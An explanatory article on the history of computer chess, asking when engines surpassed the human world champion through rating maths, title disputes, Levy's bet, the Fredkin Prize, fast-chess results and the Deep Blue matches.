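# When Computers Surpassed the World Chess Champion

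## What it means to surpass the world chess champion

For decades, the best-known goal of computer chess was to defeat the human world champion. Chess engines (the programs, as distinct from the hardware they run on) began to beat strong players in the late 1980s. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a machine that IBM built for chess, won a six-game match in New York against Garry Kasparov, the Russian who had become world champion in 1985. That match is the usual answer to when computers overtook people at chess.

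Other dates are also defensible. Kasparov had already lost a fast game to an engine in 1994 and a slow one in 1996. But many observers of the 1997 match denied that machines were now the stronger players, and later analyses tend to put the date around 2005 or 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a short study of how long machines took to get from beginner to superhuman play, puts it at 2006.

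| Date | Event | Sense of "surpassed" |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Chess Genius knocks Kasparov out of a rapid tournament | Beat the champion in fast chess |
| February 1996 | Deep Blue wins one game against Kasparov but loses the match | Beat the champion in one slow game |
| May 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov 3½–2½ | Beat the champion in a slow match |
| 2005 | Hydra, a machine built for chess, beats Michael Adams, seventh in the world, 5½–½; three engines beat three former champions 8–4 | Won by wide margins, though not against a reigning champion |
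| 2006 | The engine Rybka 1.2 reaches a rating of 2902; the human record is 2851 | Higher measured strength |
| December 2006 | Deep Fritz, on a computer with two ordinary Intel processors, beats the champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 | Beat the champion in a slow match on hardware anyone could buy |

Nobody disputes these scores, although Kasparov has disputed how IBM achieved one of them. People disagree about which result counts as surpassing the world champion, and the answer depends on some conventions of tournament chess.

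### Points, draws and the clock

Under the International Chess Federation's (FIDE) Laws of Chess, a win scores one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A match is a series of games between the same two players, and the player with the higher total wins, so 3½ points are enough to win a six-game match. Deep Blue scored 3½ points in 1997 with two wins and three draws.

Draws are common in top-level chess because a player who cannot win has several ways to avoid losing. The players can agree to a draw, or one of them can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stronger players make fewer of the mistakes that turn a level position into a lost one, so the share of draws rises with skill. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analyzed 7.7 million tournament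 games and found that draws made up 22% of games between ordinary club players and 40% at about the level of an international master. Evenly matched players at higher levels draw around half their games, according to Berg (2020) in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. The best engines draw as many as 84% of their games against one another.

World championship matches can be close or even tied. When Kramnik took Kasparov's title in London in 2000, he won two games, lost none and drew thirteen. Four years later he tied 7–7 with his challenger, Peter Leko, and kept the title under the match rules. No such rule covers a tie between a champion and an engine, and three matches between engines and top players were tied in 2002 and 2003.

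Colour also matters, because White moves first and scores roughly 54 to 56% of the points, by the figures Milvang cites. A match evens this out by alternating colours, which a single game cannot do. Deep Blue had White in the game it won in 1996.

Thinking time also matters. In the matches discussed here, classical chess, the slow form, gave each player about two hours for the first 40 moves, an average of three minutes a move. FIDE's current Laws define rapid chess as a game in which each player has more than 10 but less than 60 minutes, and blitz as one in which each has 10 minutes or less. If the clock adds seconds after every move, the total includes the time added over 60 moves. Under FIDE's (2023) rating regulations, a game involving a player of master strength counts towards a classical rating only if each side has at least 120 minutes, again assuming 60 moves.

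Short time limits hurt people more than engines, since in ten seconds a person can overlook a simple threat, while an engine that examines millions of positions a second can still calculate a good deal. Engines therefore beat the best humans at fast chess before they could do so at slow chess, and the two milestones need separate dates. Fast games still count to some extent, since the chess authorities used them to break ties for the world title in 1998 and 2006.

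### Ratings

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, the Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master who devised it. FIDE adopted the system in 1970. A rating is fitted to results, and only differences between ratings carry any meaning. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For two equal players d is 0 and the formula gives 0.5. With a lead of 100 points, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 comes to 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64 points from 100 games. With a lead of 400 points the power of ten is exactly 0.1, and 1/1.1 is 0.91. (The official FIDE table has 0.92 at 400 points, because it follows the bell curve that Elo first assumed and not the formula above.)

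An expected score is not a probability of winning, as Berg points out, because draws contribute to it. It equals the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Take a player at 2800, with White, against one at 2700. Berg's fitted equation for draws gives about 46% for such a pairing. Half of that is 23 points of the expected 64, which leaves the favourite winning about 41% of the games and the underdog about 13%. The favourite is clearly better and still fails to win most of the time. (The calculation leaves out White's advantage, which the Elo formula ignores.)

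Official ratings change slowly. After each game, FIDE subtracts the expected score from the actual score, multiplies the result by ten for a top player, and adds it to the player's rating. A grandmaster who beats an equal gains five points, and one who loses a six-game match 2½–3½ to an equal loses five points, too small a change to mark a new era. Deep Blue had no FIDE rating, and under the current regulations a match against an unrated opponent does not count. Human and engine ratings also come mostly from separate pools of games, so the same number on both lists does not necessarily indicate the same strength.

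A performance rating is the Elo rating that would best explain a player's results in a single event. FIDE calculates it by finding the rating difference that would have predicted the player's score and adding it to the opponents' average rating. By FIDE's conversion table, a score of 3½ out of 6 is a performance 57 points above the opponent's rating, a 4–2 win is 125 points above, and a 5½–½ win is 401 points above.

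Performance ratings are unreliable on small samples. No finite rating difference predicts a perfect score, so FIDE uses a nominal difference of 800 points. Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov, which put its performance rating 800 points above his rating. By the end of the six-game match, it was 125 points below.

### Which champion

From 1993 until October 2006, chess had two world champions at a time, so the phrase "the world champion" was ambiguous. In 1993 Kasparov and his official challenger, Nigel Short of England, broke with FIDE and played their title match under a new body, the Professional Chess Association. Kasparov won 12½–7½. FIDE stripped him of its title and arranged its own match, which the former champion Anatoly Karpov won. Kasparov's title, known as the classical title, passed only to someone who beat its holder. The FIDE title changed hands more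 often. Infoplease's *Chess* lists Alexander Khalifman, Viswanathan Anand, Ruslan Ponomariov, Rustam Kasimdzhanov and Veselin Topalov as its winners between 1999 and 2005.

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the classical champion, in 1997, Karpov held the FIDE title. This is a weak objection to the 1997 date, because Kasparov topped the rating list both when he defended his title in 1995 and when he lost it in 2000, whereas Karpov was third in 1996 and sixth by January 1998. FIDE's own list of titleholders, *chess champions*, now also includes Kasparov for 1993–2000 and Kramnik for 2000–2006.

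The split causes more trouble for the later matches, where publicity tended to call any past or present title-holder a champion.

| Contest | Classical champion | FIDE champion | Title held by the human side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 and 1997, Deep Blue v. Kasparov | Kasparov | Karpov | Classical |
| 1998, Rebel 10 v. Anand | Kasparov | Karpov | None |
| October 2002, Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | Kramnik | Ponomariov | Classical |
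| January 2003, Deep Junior v. Kasparov | Kramnik | Ponomariov | None |
| November 2003, X3D Fritz v. Kasparov | Kramnik | Ponomariov | None |
| October 2004, three engines v. Ponomariov, Topalov and Sergey Karjakin | Kramnik | Kasimdzhanov | None |
| June 2005, Hydra v. Adams | Kramnik | Kasimdzhanov | None |
| November 2005, three engines v. Khalifman, Ponomariov and Kasimdzhanov | Kramnik | Topalov | None |
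| November–December 2006, Deep Fritz v. Kramnik | Kramnik | Kramnik | Undivided title |

Kramnik had reunited the titles only weeks before that last match, by beating Topalov in a rapid playoff after their classical games finished 6–6. Only four of these contests therefore involved a reigning champion. Engines won two (1997 and 2006), lost one and tied one. Under the literal wording, a computer against the sitting world champion at classical speed, the evidence consists of 26 games, spread over ten years and four different versions of the machine.

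The champion is also not always the best player. Kasparov held no title in 2003, but he continued to lead the rating list until he retired. Kramnik was fourth in the world before the reunification match, with a rating of 2743 to Topalov's 2813. The 2006 comparison in the first table avoids this problem by ignoring titles and measuring Rybka against the highest rating any human had reached, which was Kasparov's.

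### Three claims in one word

"Surpass" can mean that an engine can win a game against the champion, that it won a particular match, or that it is stronger on average. People who disagree about when computers surpassed the champion are often using different definitions.

A single win shows that an engine can beat the champion, and one had done so at classical speed by the end of February 1996. But an engine can win a game and still be a good deal weaker. The 2700 player in the example above wins about 13% of games against the 2800 player. If the games are independent and that rate holds throughout, the weaker player has a 56% chance of winning at least one game out of six. A champion who plays enough games against a somewhat weaker opponent will eventually lose one, and when that happens depends partly on how often they play.

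A match result is a harder test and attracts more attention, since both sides know in advance what they are playing for, but it covers only one series under one set of terms. The better player can lose a short match, and the terms (such as who may study whose games and who may change what between rounds) can favour either side. AI Impacts accepts that Deep Blue beat Kasparov under tournament conditions in 1997 but says this does not imply that the machine had the higher Elo rating.

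Being stronger on average means having an expected score above one half over a long run of games under stated conditions. Most people probably mean this when they say that computers are better than humans at chess. It is the only one of the three senses that no single event can prove. It has to be estimated, with a margin of error, so the resulting date is closer to a period than a single day.

Rating leads can be small. Rybka's 2902 is 51 points above Kasparov's 2851. If both ratings were on the same scale, that gap would predict a score of 57%, or about 3.4 points in a six-game match. Deep Blue scored 3.5 in 1997. By this measure, the margin that dates the crossover to 2006 is almost the same as the one that failed to convince people nine years earlier, so the case for the later date has to rest on how many games each figure is based on and who played them.

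## What bets and prizes said would count

Some people defined what would count long before any engine came near the champion. Their definitions matter because nobody could have fitted them to the events of 1996 and 1997. The best known are a forecast from 1957, a bet from 1968 and a prize from 1980. Read strictly, the forecast has still not come true. In 1989, eleven years after the bet expired, an engine first did what the bet had described. The prize went to the makers of Deep Blue in 1997.

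### A computer as titleholder

Herbert Simon told a 1957 meeting of the Operations Research Society of America that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" unless "the rules bar it from competition". He and Allen Newell, both pioneers of artificial intelligence, had written the forecast together. Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, traced it to that meeting and to an article in the journal *Operations Research* a year later. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage.

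To become world champion, a player normally has to get through a series of elimination events and then win a title match, so beating the champion in other games is not enough. David Levy, who entered the series as champion of Scotland, described its early stages in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). The leading players in regional "zonal" tournaments went on to an "interzonal". In the early 1970s FIDE held its championship every three years, so even a strong new entrant could wait years for a title match.

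The bodies that run the championship have never let an engine enter. Simon and Newell's forecast made an exception for this case, so it predicts nothing while engines are barred. Taken literally, the earliest well-known criterion therefore gives no date for when computers surpassed the champion, however strong engines become.

Rules were looser at lower levels of chess. Carnegie-Mellon University's press release *Chess match* (1977) reports that the engine Chess 4.5 finished first in the Minnesota Open, a tournament for people, in February 1977. In the 1980s the Star Tribune reported that the reigning chess champion of Mississippi was a computer. Schaeffer, Treloar and colleagues (1993) describe how their checkers (draughts) program, Chinook, earned a match for the human world title through its results in human tournaments. Marion Tinsley defended the title in August 1992 with four wins,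 two losses and 33 draws. A world title that engines can contest is therefore a workable condition, but chess never adopted one.

Later writers have tended to replace the condition with an easier one. *ComputerChess History*, written while Kasparov was still unbeaten, says the prediction was that machines would "defeat all humans" within ten years, and mentions neither a title nor the proviso. Conversable Economist checks the prediction against Deep Blue's win in 1997, but that was a private match against one opponent, without qualifying events or their rules. After losing, Kasparov demanded that Deep Blue enter normal competition, which was closer to the original condition.

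### Levy's bet

A bet avoids the question of eligibility by naming an opponent who is willing to play. In August 1968 Levy, then a programming assistant at Glasgow University, was at a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on machine intelligence. He beat John McCarthy of Stanford, a leading researcher in artificial intelligence, in a friendly game. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that it would not. McCarthy called across the room to their host, Donald Michie, who asked for half of the bet.

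Sources give different stakes because the sum grew. A photograph caption, the Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6* (1978), has only the original £500. Byte (1978), a computer magazine that covered the deciding match, has £1,250. Levy's oral history explains the difference:

| Bettor | Stake against Levy | When |
|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy | £250 | 1968 |
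| Donald Michie | £250, later £500 | 1968, raised around 1974 |
| Seymour Papert of MIT | £250 | About 1969 |
| Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess programmer | £250 | About 1971 |

The final stake was therefore £1,250, of which Levy collected £1,000. In a February 1979 letter reprinted in Chess Programming Wiki's *David Levy*, he wrote that three of his opponents in the bet had paid promptly but Kozdrowicki had not.

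Levy recalled that "there was never a written document" for his bet with McCarthy. They shook hands on the condition that Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978. The number of games, the treatment of a tie and the right to a rematch were settled later by agreement.

Those later agreements differed on what a tied match would mean. For a match in April 1977 between Levy and Chess 4.5, Carnegie-Mellon University announced that Levy could have a rematch if he lost or tied, but the engine could not have one in that session if it lost. Levy remembered the match as two games long. He won the first, and they didn't play the second because the engine could no longer win the match. Byte reports that he beat several other challengers the same way. For the deciding match in 1978, the two sides agreed on six games and that Levy needed only three points to win the bet, so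 a tie would have won it for him.

### Toronto, 1978

The opponent in the deciding match was Chess 4.7, a program written by David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University. It ran on a Control Data Cyber 176, a very powerful computer in Minnesota, and sent its moves by telephone to a glass booth at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto.

Levy's plan was anti-computer play. The programs of the time calculated short sequences well but handled long-term plans poorly, so he avoided tactics and made quiet moves whose purpose would emerge much later. This nearly failed in the first game. Chess 4.7 found a knight sacrifice so strong that Levy later said he would have resigned at once to a human master who had played it. He played on, trusting in his endgame, and drew, then won the second and third games comfortably.

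With 2½ points from three games, Levy decided to try the kind of play that suited Chess 4.7. For the fourth game he chose the Greco Counter Gambit, a risky opening he had been discussing with a Toronto street player who called it the "Smash-Crash". Chess 4.7 won, and Byte called it the first computer victory over a master in tournament-level play. Levy went back to quiet chess and won the fifth game.

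That made the score 3½–1½. Some accounts give 4½–1½, but that can't be right because it adds up to six games and the match ended after five. Chess Programming Wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the moves of all five games, which were, in order, a draw, two wins for Levy, a loss and a win. Levy's account and Byte's game-by-game report agree.

The match also ran past the bet's deadline. It began on 26 August, but the third game took place on 2 September, after the date Levy and McCarthy had agreed on. Levy led 1½–½ at the end of August. If he had gone on to lose, the late games could have put the bet in dispute, but he won the match and nobody seems to have objected to the delay.

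Under the rating formula, Levy's 70% score corresponds to a lead of about 147 points. Levy thought the true gap was at least 200, since he had lost the fourth game by taking an unnecessary risk. That loss was an engine's first win over a master, though the engine clearly lost the match. If the bet had been on a single game, people would now describe the Toronto result very differently.

McCarthy had also assumed a condition that was never part of the bet. When he sent Levy his cheque, he said he did not mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to do the job. Progress had come instead from what programmers call brute force, in which engines examine enormous numbers of positions with little chess knowledge. A brute-force win would still have counted under the agreed terms, and McCarthy would have collected on a result that he did not regard as the one he had predicted.

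### What happened when Levy kept playing

In 1979 Levy made a second bet, for $1,000 over five years, with the computer scientist Dan McCracken. He won that one too. In 1984 he beat Cray Blitz, then the world computer champion. He remembered the score as 4–0, though one of the points may have been a forfeit after a hardware fault.

Levy also put up $1,000 towards a $5,000 prize for the first team whose program won a match against him, and *Omni* magazine supplied the rest. In 2005 he remembered this as an open-ended offer that he made after the Cray Blitz match, but *Byte* had reported a $5,000 offer from him, with a five-year limit, in December 1978. The printed report is better evidence for the earlier offer than his memory, and the open-ended prize may have been a successor to the 1978 offer.

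Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, won the prize in London in December 1989 by beating Levy 4–0, the score he had predicted. This was the first time an engine did what McCarthy had described in 1968, but Levy was out of practice, having given up competitive play against people in 1978. He still thought Deep Thought was stronger than he had been at his best. He had also never been close to the top. The 1977 press release listed him at 2375 and the former world champion Bobby Fischer at 2800. The bet therefore dates when engines passed a strong master, about eight years before one beat the champion in a match.

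### The Fredkin Prize

In 1980, Carnegie Mellon University began offering the Fredkin Prize, named after the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. The prize was $100,000 for a computer that beat the world champion, with smaller sums for two intermediate goals.

The first step, worth $5,000, was a master's rating in tournament play. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won it with their machine Belle and received the award in New York in 1983.

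The second prize was worth $10,000 and had the most precise test of any of these schemes. It required a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games, according to a message of 17 December 1988 by Feng-hsiung Hsu of the Deep Thought team, collected in Nagle and Hsu (1988). Deep Thought had achieved about 2660, but Hsu added that the result would be official only once the US Chess Federation had certified the games. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the games had to come from human tournaments, so games against other engines or a private match with one chosen opponent would not count.

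The prize required a rating of 2500 on the American scale, which Levy put about 150 points above the international one in 1978. By that estimate, the requirement was about 2350 internationally, close to Levy's own level, though the gap may have changed in the following ten years. FIDE requires 2500 on its own scale for the grandmaster title, so Time overstated the test when it described the prize as an award for reaching "a grand-master rating". Deep Thought's 2660 would convert to about 2510, so the machine seems to have played at roughly grandmaster strength, even though the prize required less.

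Descriptions of the $100,000 condition differ more seriously:

- The Star Tribune has the prize going to the first computer that "wins the world championship", which is Simon and Newell's condition without the proviso.
- The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* has it going out the first time a computer beat "a world chess champion".
- EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* has the first computer to defeat the champion "under standard tournament conditions".

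The choice among these standards would have determined who won the money, if anyone. Under the first, the prize would still be unclaimed. Chess Genius's win in a rapid game in 1994 fits the second. The third excludes that game but not Deep Blue's single win in February 1996.

Carnegie Mellon gave the award to Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane in July 1997, after Deep Blue had won a six-game match. The university, which ran the prize and in effect judged it, therefore took "beat" to mean winning a match. It also accepted Kasparov's title as the one that counted, a choice it would not have faced in 1980, before the title split. Both were judgment calls that look reasonable, but the university had a connection to the winner because Deep Blue had grown out of chips that Hsu designed there as a doctoral student.

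### What the terms fixed

| | Simon and Newell, 1957 | Levy's first bet, 1968 | Fredkin, $10,000 | Fredkin, $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Holder of the world title | Levy | Entrants in human tournaments | World champion |
| Number of games | As the title rules require | Open; later two, then six | 25 in a row | Not in the descriptions above |
| Time limit | As the title rules require | Tournament play | Tournament play | Tournament play, in EBSCO's version |
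| Deadline | 1967 | End of August 1978 | None | None |
| Judge | None named | The bettors | US Chess Federation certified the games | Carnegie Mellon |
| First satisfied | Never | 1989, after the deadline | 1988 | 1997 |

The $10,000 test is the only one of the four with a fixed number of games, and it comes nearest to measuring average strength. The games were against many opponents, and an outside body checked them. Its weak point is the phrase "25 consecutive games", because an engine that plays often gets another chance with each new run of 25. The $100,000 test depended on a single opponent and was eventually decided over six games.

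Levy's bet caused the least argument even though its terms were the vaguest. The people who might have disputed the result had settled the terms as they went along, and most of them were friends. The organizers of a public prize cannot rely on that, because strangers who read about it in the newspapers may also dispute the result.

As far as the surviving descriptions show, none of these schemes covered who could change the program between games or how anyone would know that its moves were its own. Doubts about whether a program was choosing its own moves had already come up at the first world computer championship, in Stockholm in 1974. The Soviet engine Kaissa played by telephone from Moscow, and some of those present wondered whether a grandmaster might be sitting beside it. Levy, who was directing the tournament, arranged for a British employee of the computer's manufacturer to sit in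 the Moscow machine room during the games.

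## Single games and the effect of time limits, 1994–1998

Levy lost a single game to an engine eleven years before he lost a match to one. Kasparov also lost single games first, but he lost them under several different time limits, so at least four games or sets of games could count as the first time an engine beat a reigning world champion.

### Four first wins

Few people count the earliest computer wins against Kasparov. In 1992 Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the German chess software company ChessBase, visited Kasparov in Cologne and brought a test version of the company's engine, Fritz. Kasparov installed it on his laptop and played about 35 blitz games, of which Fritz won four. In an account published by ChessBase (2021), Friedel describes this as the first time Kasparov had lost to a computer. However, these were private practice games, and the account comes from someone who sold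 the engine.

Kasparov lost a five-minute game to Fritz on 20 May 1994, at a one-day tournament in Munich sponsored by Intel. Fritz ran on a PC with Intel's new Pentium processor and played against 17 grandmasters. It beat nine of them, including Kasparov, Anand, Kramnik and Short, and tied with Kasparov for first place. William Hartston reported in The Independent that Kasparov then won the play-off 4–1 (*Kasparov is the only man able to beat Fritz*, 1994). Kasparov lost only one game to Fritz that day, but soon afterwards he lost another in a demonstration on German television.

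The next loss was at a slower speed, in the Intel World Chess Grand Prix in London. This was a knockout for 15 grandmasters and one engine, Chess Genius, with 25 minutes per player per game. On 31 August 1994 Genius knocked Kasparov out in the first round by winning their first game and drawing the second. According to Crowther (1994), *Intel Speed Chess Grand Prix. LONDON*, Genius then beat the grandmaster Predrag Nikolić 2–0 and lost 0–2 to Anand in the semi-final. According to the chess database entry *Chess Genius (Computer)*, it was the first computer to beat a world champion at a time limit slower than blitz.

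Kasparov first lost to a computer at classical speed in Philadelphia on 10 February 1996, in the opening game of his six-game match with Deep Blue. Hartston (1996), in *Microchip challenger proves too good for Kasparov*, reported that no reigning champion had lost to a machine at the usual tournament speed before, and also mentioned Kasparov's earlier loss in London.

| Date | Engine | Time limit | Result | First of what |
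|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, Cologne | Fritz (test version) | Blitz, informal | 4 wins in about 35 games | Any game against a reigning champion |
| May 1994, Munich | Fritz | 5 minutes each | Won their tournament game, lost the play-off 1–4 | Apparently, any tournament game |
| August 1994, London | Chess Genius | 25 minutes each | 1½–½ | A game slower than blitz, and a two-game match |
| February 1996, Philadelphia | Deep Blue | 40 moves in two hours | Won game 1 | A classical game |

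Later accounts often leave out the time limit. National Geographic's *Feb 10, 1996 CE* says Deep Blue was the first computer to win any game against a reigning champion, and EBSCO adds that no machine had ever beaten Kasparov before. Both statements are wrong, because he had already lost to computers in public in Munich and London. *Kasparov Loses to Deep Blue*, an entry on a website about the history of information, dates the first loss "under tournament conditions" to May 1997. That is when he first lost a match under those conditions, but he had lost a game under them fifteen months earlier.

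### Why fast chess favours engines

A five-minute game that lasts 60 moves allows five seconds a move, 36 times less than the three minutes of classical chess.

The shorter time in blitz reduces how far an engine can look ahead by surprisingly little. Johnstone (1995), in *How Kasparov beat a Genius*, explained that each further step, meaning one move by one side, multiplies the number of positions by 30 or 40, roughly the number of moves a player can choose from. An engine that examined every move would therefore look ahead only about one step less in blitz than in classical chess. Real engines skip moves that cannot change their choice. At best this reduces the multiplier to about its square root, or six, and the engine then loses two steps. Genius examined about 100,000 positions a second, so it could still examine half a million in five seconds.

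Extra time does little to help an engine, for the same reason. Peter Millican, a lecturer in artificial intelligence who also played correspondence chess at master level, told Johnstone that he would not trust his PC to find the best move in a correspondence game even if it ran all night. Plans in such games can take 20 moves to pay off, and engines then could not look that far ahead in the time available.

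People play worse when they have less time, but researchers disagree about how much worse. Chabris and Hearst compared rapid and classical games between the same top grandmasters, using an engine to count blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the engine's choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid ones. In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet (2003) replied that a 36% rise is not obviously large when thinking time has fallen more than sixfold. He also objected that the engine caught only gross errors, whereas top players more often lose through a series of small ones.

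Gobet had earlier worked on the question with Herbert Simon, who made the 1957 forecast. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied Kasparov's results when he played several strong opponents at once and so had much less time for each move. His playing strength fell only slightly, and they took this as evidence that experts rely mainly on recognizing familiar patterns, which takes little time.

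Players in the rapid Monaco games that Chabris and Hearst studied still had nearly 30 seconds a move, so these findings may not apply to blitz. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) looked at online games between players rated 1200 to 2500, mostly played at blitz speed or faster. The average move lost the equivalent of 0.6 pawns when players had more than half their time left, and 1.36 pawns when they had less than 5%. Some of that difference could come from the positions, because players short of time are usually deep into a game.

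To separate the two effects, Dziwniel and Lu trained a model to imitate human moves and ran it on the same positions with different clock readings. Given the real clock reading, it blundered in 11.4% of positions where the player was in severe time trouble, close to the human rate of 11.6%. When the reading was changed to show plenty of time, the model's rate fell to 9.0%, so the shortage of time alone raised it by about a quarter.

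The difficulty of a position can matter more than the time left on the clock. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, rated positions by the share of legal moves that were blunders. Amateurs with about ten seconds left blundered less often than amateurs who had over a minute left but faced positions where that share was 20 percentage points higher. An engine can therefore cause more mistakes under any time limit by steering the game into tactical complications, and a short time limit adds to them.

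The effects of shorter time limits on people and engines can be roughly compared in Elo points. *Beyond Blitz*, a chess.com blog post, says that a person plays about 700 points worse with three minutes for a game than with 90. That is a thirtyfold difference in time, or nearly five doublings. For engines, the programmers' discussion *Computer Chess Strength* cites a 1982 estimate by Ken Thompson, one of Belle's makers, that doubling the computing power added about 100 points. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass puts the past gain at about 70 points and the gain for today's best engines at almost zero. At 70 to 100 points each, five doublings add 350 to 500 points, so an engine of the 1990s would have gained 200 points or more on a person by switching from slow chess to blitz. These figures come from blogs and forums, and engine estimates are usually based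 on games between engines, so only the direction of the result deserves much trust.

### Anand against Rebel, July 1998

If short time limits favour engines, a player should do worse against the same engine as the games get faster. A match on the Italian island of Ischia came close to testing this. Anand, then ranked second in the world, played eight games in three days against Rebel 10, an engine by the Dutch programmer Ed Schröder.

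| Time limit | Games | Rebel | Anand | Rebel's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, 5 minutes each | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 15 minutes each | 2 | 1½ | ½ | 75% |
| Classical | 2 | ½ | 1½ | 25% |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |

Rebel ran on a PC with an AMD processor. In a statement quoted on Rebel's *Press releases* page, AMD said anyone could buy the system, but Microprocessor Report's *K6-2 Checkmates Chessmaster* (1998) described it as a "souped-up PC" with special cooling. Before the match, the developers' page, Rebel (1998), gave Rebel's speed as 200,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million.

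The games support the argument about time. Rediff's *Speedy rebel blitzes Anand* (1998) reports that Anand lost the first 15-minute game on time, although the printed moves end with his resignation. In the second, he was a pawn up but had to settle for a draw because he was short of time. In the last classical game, by contrast, Rebel was running short of time and Anand had plenty, according to Rediff's *Vishy pips Rebel in classic chess* (1998).

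Schröder gave a different reason for that last loss. He told Aaron, in *REBEL Not To Play Other Computers*, that Rebel had overvalued four connected pawns that Anand could easily stop, and that any computer would have lost the game. A longer search doesn't reliably correct this kind of error, because the engine applies the same faulty judgment to every position it reaches. A person with more time can notice that the pawns are harmless.

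Rediff concluded that computers had the advantage over people in fast chess but not in slow chess. Eight games is a small sample for that conclusion. Anand's lead at classical speed came from a single win, and if Rebel had won that game, it would have scored 75% at all three speeds. Anand was not clearly better in the drawn game before it either. Rediff's *Rebel holds Anand to draw* (1998) suggested that he, rather than Rebel, had held on for the draw.

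Another problem is that Anand played all six fast games on one day and the classical games afterwards, when he had seen more of his opponent. Rebel also had new "anti-grandmaster" settings for this match. Its developers expected Anand to prepare against the version already on sale, so they tried to make the new one play differently. Any surprise would have hurt him most in the blitz games, which came first.

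Rapid results from other events were less one-sided. About a month earlier, Anand had beaten Fritz 1½–½ in Frankfurt, and Schröder considered Fritz and Rebel equal when they played each other. Across both matches, Anand scored two points out of four against PCs at rapid speed. Kasparov also scored two out of four against Genius after winning a two-game rematch 1½–½ in Cologne in May 1995, also with 25 minutes each, though Hartston (1995) called it "a close shave" in his chess column. Johnstone wrote that month that people and engines were about even at 25 minutes and people seemed better in slower games. The available games fit that view, but there were too few to show a modest difference in strength either way.

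### Whether one win should count

A single win can be counted as the milestone because it disproves a definite claim. Hartston recalled in 1994 that ten years earlier, grandmasters had been saying no computer would ever play at their level. In 1985 Kasparov had played 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. A loss to an engine was therefore significant, and later results cannot undo it or change its date. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a classical game on 10 February 1996.

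A single win is poor evidence of who was stronger. In the 1992 practice games, Fritz lost 31 to Kasparov and won four. Under a rule that counted any win, engines passed the champion at blitz in that session, even though Kasparov won nearly eight games for each one he lost. If he had stopped after a handful of games, he might not have lost any, and the same engine would not yet have counted as passing him.

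After winning the first game of the 1996 match on 10 February, Deep Blue drew two of the remaining five games against Kasparov and lost three, losing the match 2–4. It scored one point from those five games, whereas a player stronger than Kasparov would be expected to score at least 2½, allowing for some luck. Five games are too few to measure a small difference in strength, but these results give no reason to think that Deep Blue was the better player when it won the first game.

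In Munich, Kasparov had also lost his first game to Fritz, in the tournament, before winning three and drawing two in the play-off for the same 4–2 total as in Philadelphia. Both losses came in open, tactical games, which suit an engine. According to The Independent's *Fritz makes short work of Nigel*, he had been tempted into a sacrificial attack in the tournament and avoided such risks in the play-off. After the Philadelphia loss, Hartston expected him to turn to closed, slow positions.

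Kasparov complained that he did not have enough time to prepare for the London games against Genius. Before the Cologne rematch, he practised against the program for about 36 hours. His complaint may have been an excuse, but he did better each time once he was familiar with the program he was playing. When a champion has hardly played an engine, its first win against him partly reflects his unfamiliarity with it, and a single game gives him no chance to adjust.

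## The 1996 and 1997 matches on the board

Kasparov and Deep Blue played twelve classical games, six in Philadelphia in February 1996 and six in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 and lost the second 2½–3½. In both matches, the side that lost the first game won the match.

| Game | White in 1996 | Result (moves) | White in 1997 | Result (moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won (37) | Kasparov | Kasparov won (45) |
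| 2 | Kasparov | Kasparov won (73) | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won (45) |
| 3 | Deep Blue | Draw (39) | Kasparov | Draw (48) |
| 4 | Kasparov | Draw (50) | Deep Blue | Draw (56) |
| 5 | Deep Blue | Kasparov won (47) | Kasparov | Draw (49) |
| 6 | Kasparov | Kasparov won (43) | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won (19) |

### Two versions of Deep Blue

IBM built a different machine for each match. Both machines chose moves as other engines did, by searching through the positions that could follow and giving each one a score measured in pawns. Unlike other engines, they used a chip designed only for chess that could do this work by itself. An IBM supercomputer divided the search among hundreds of these chips and looked further ahead in lines that seemed critical.

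The 1996 version examined about 100 million positions a second and the 1997 version about 200 million. *Deep Blue rediscovered* (Sadler, 2024), an English grandmaster's introduction to the games, gives a maximum of 330 million during the 1997 match, while a chess column in Cape Argus (2024) reports that the machine sometimes reached a billion. With 500 chips each examining two million positions a second, the machine could have reached roughly a billion if no chip were ever idle, but in play it reached at most a third of that.

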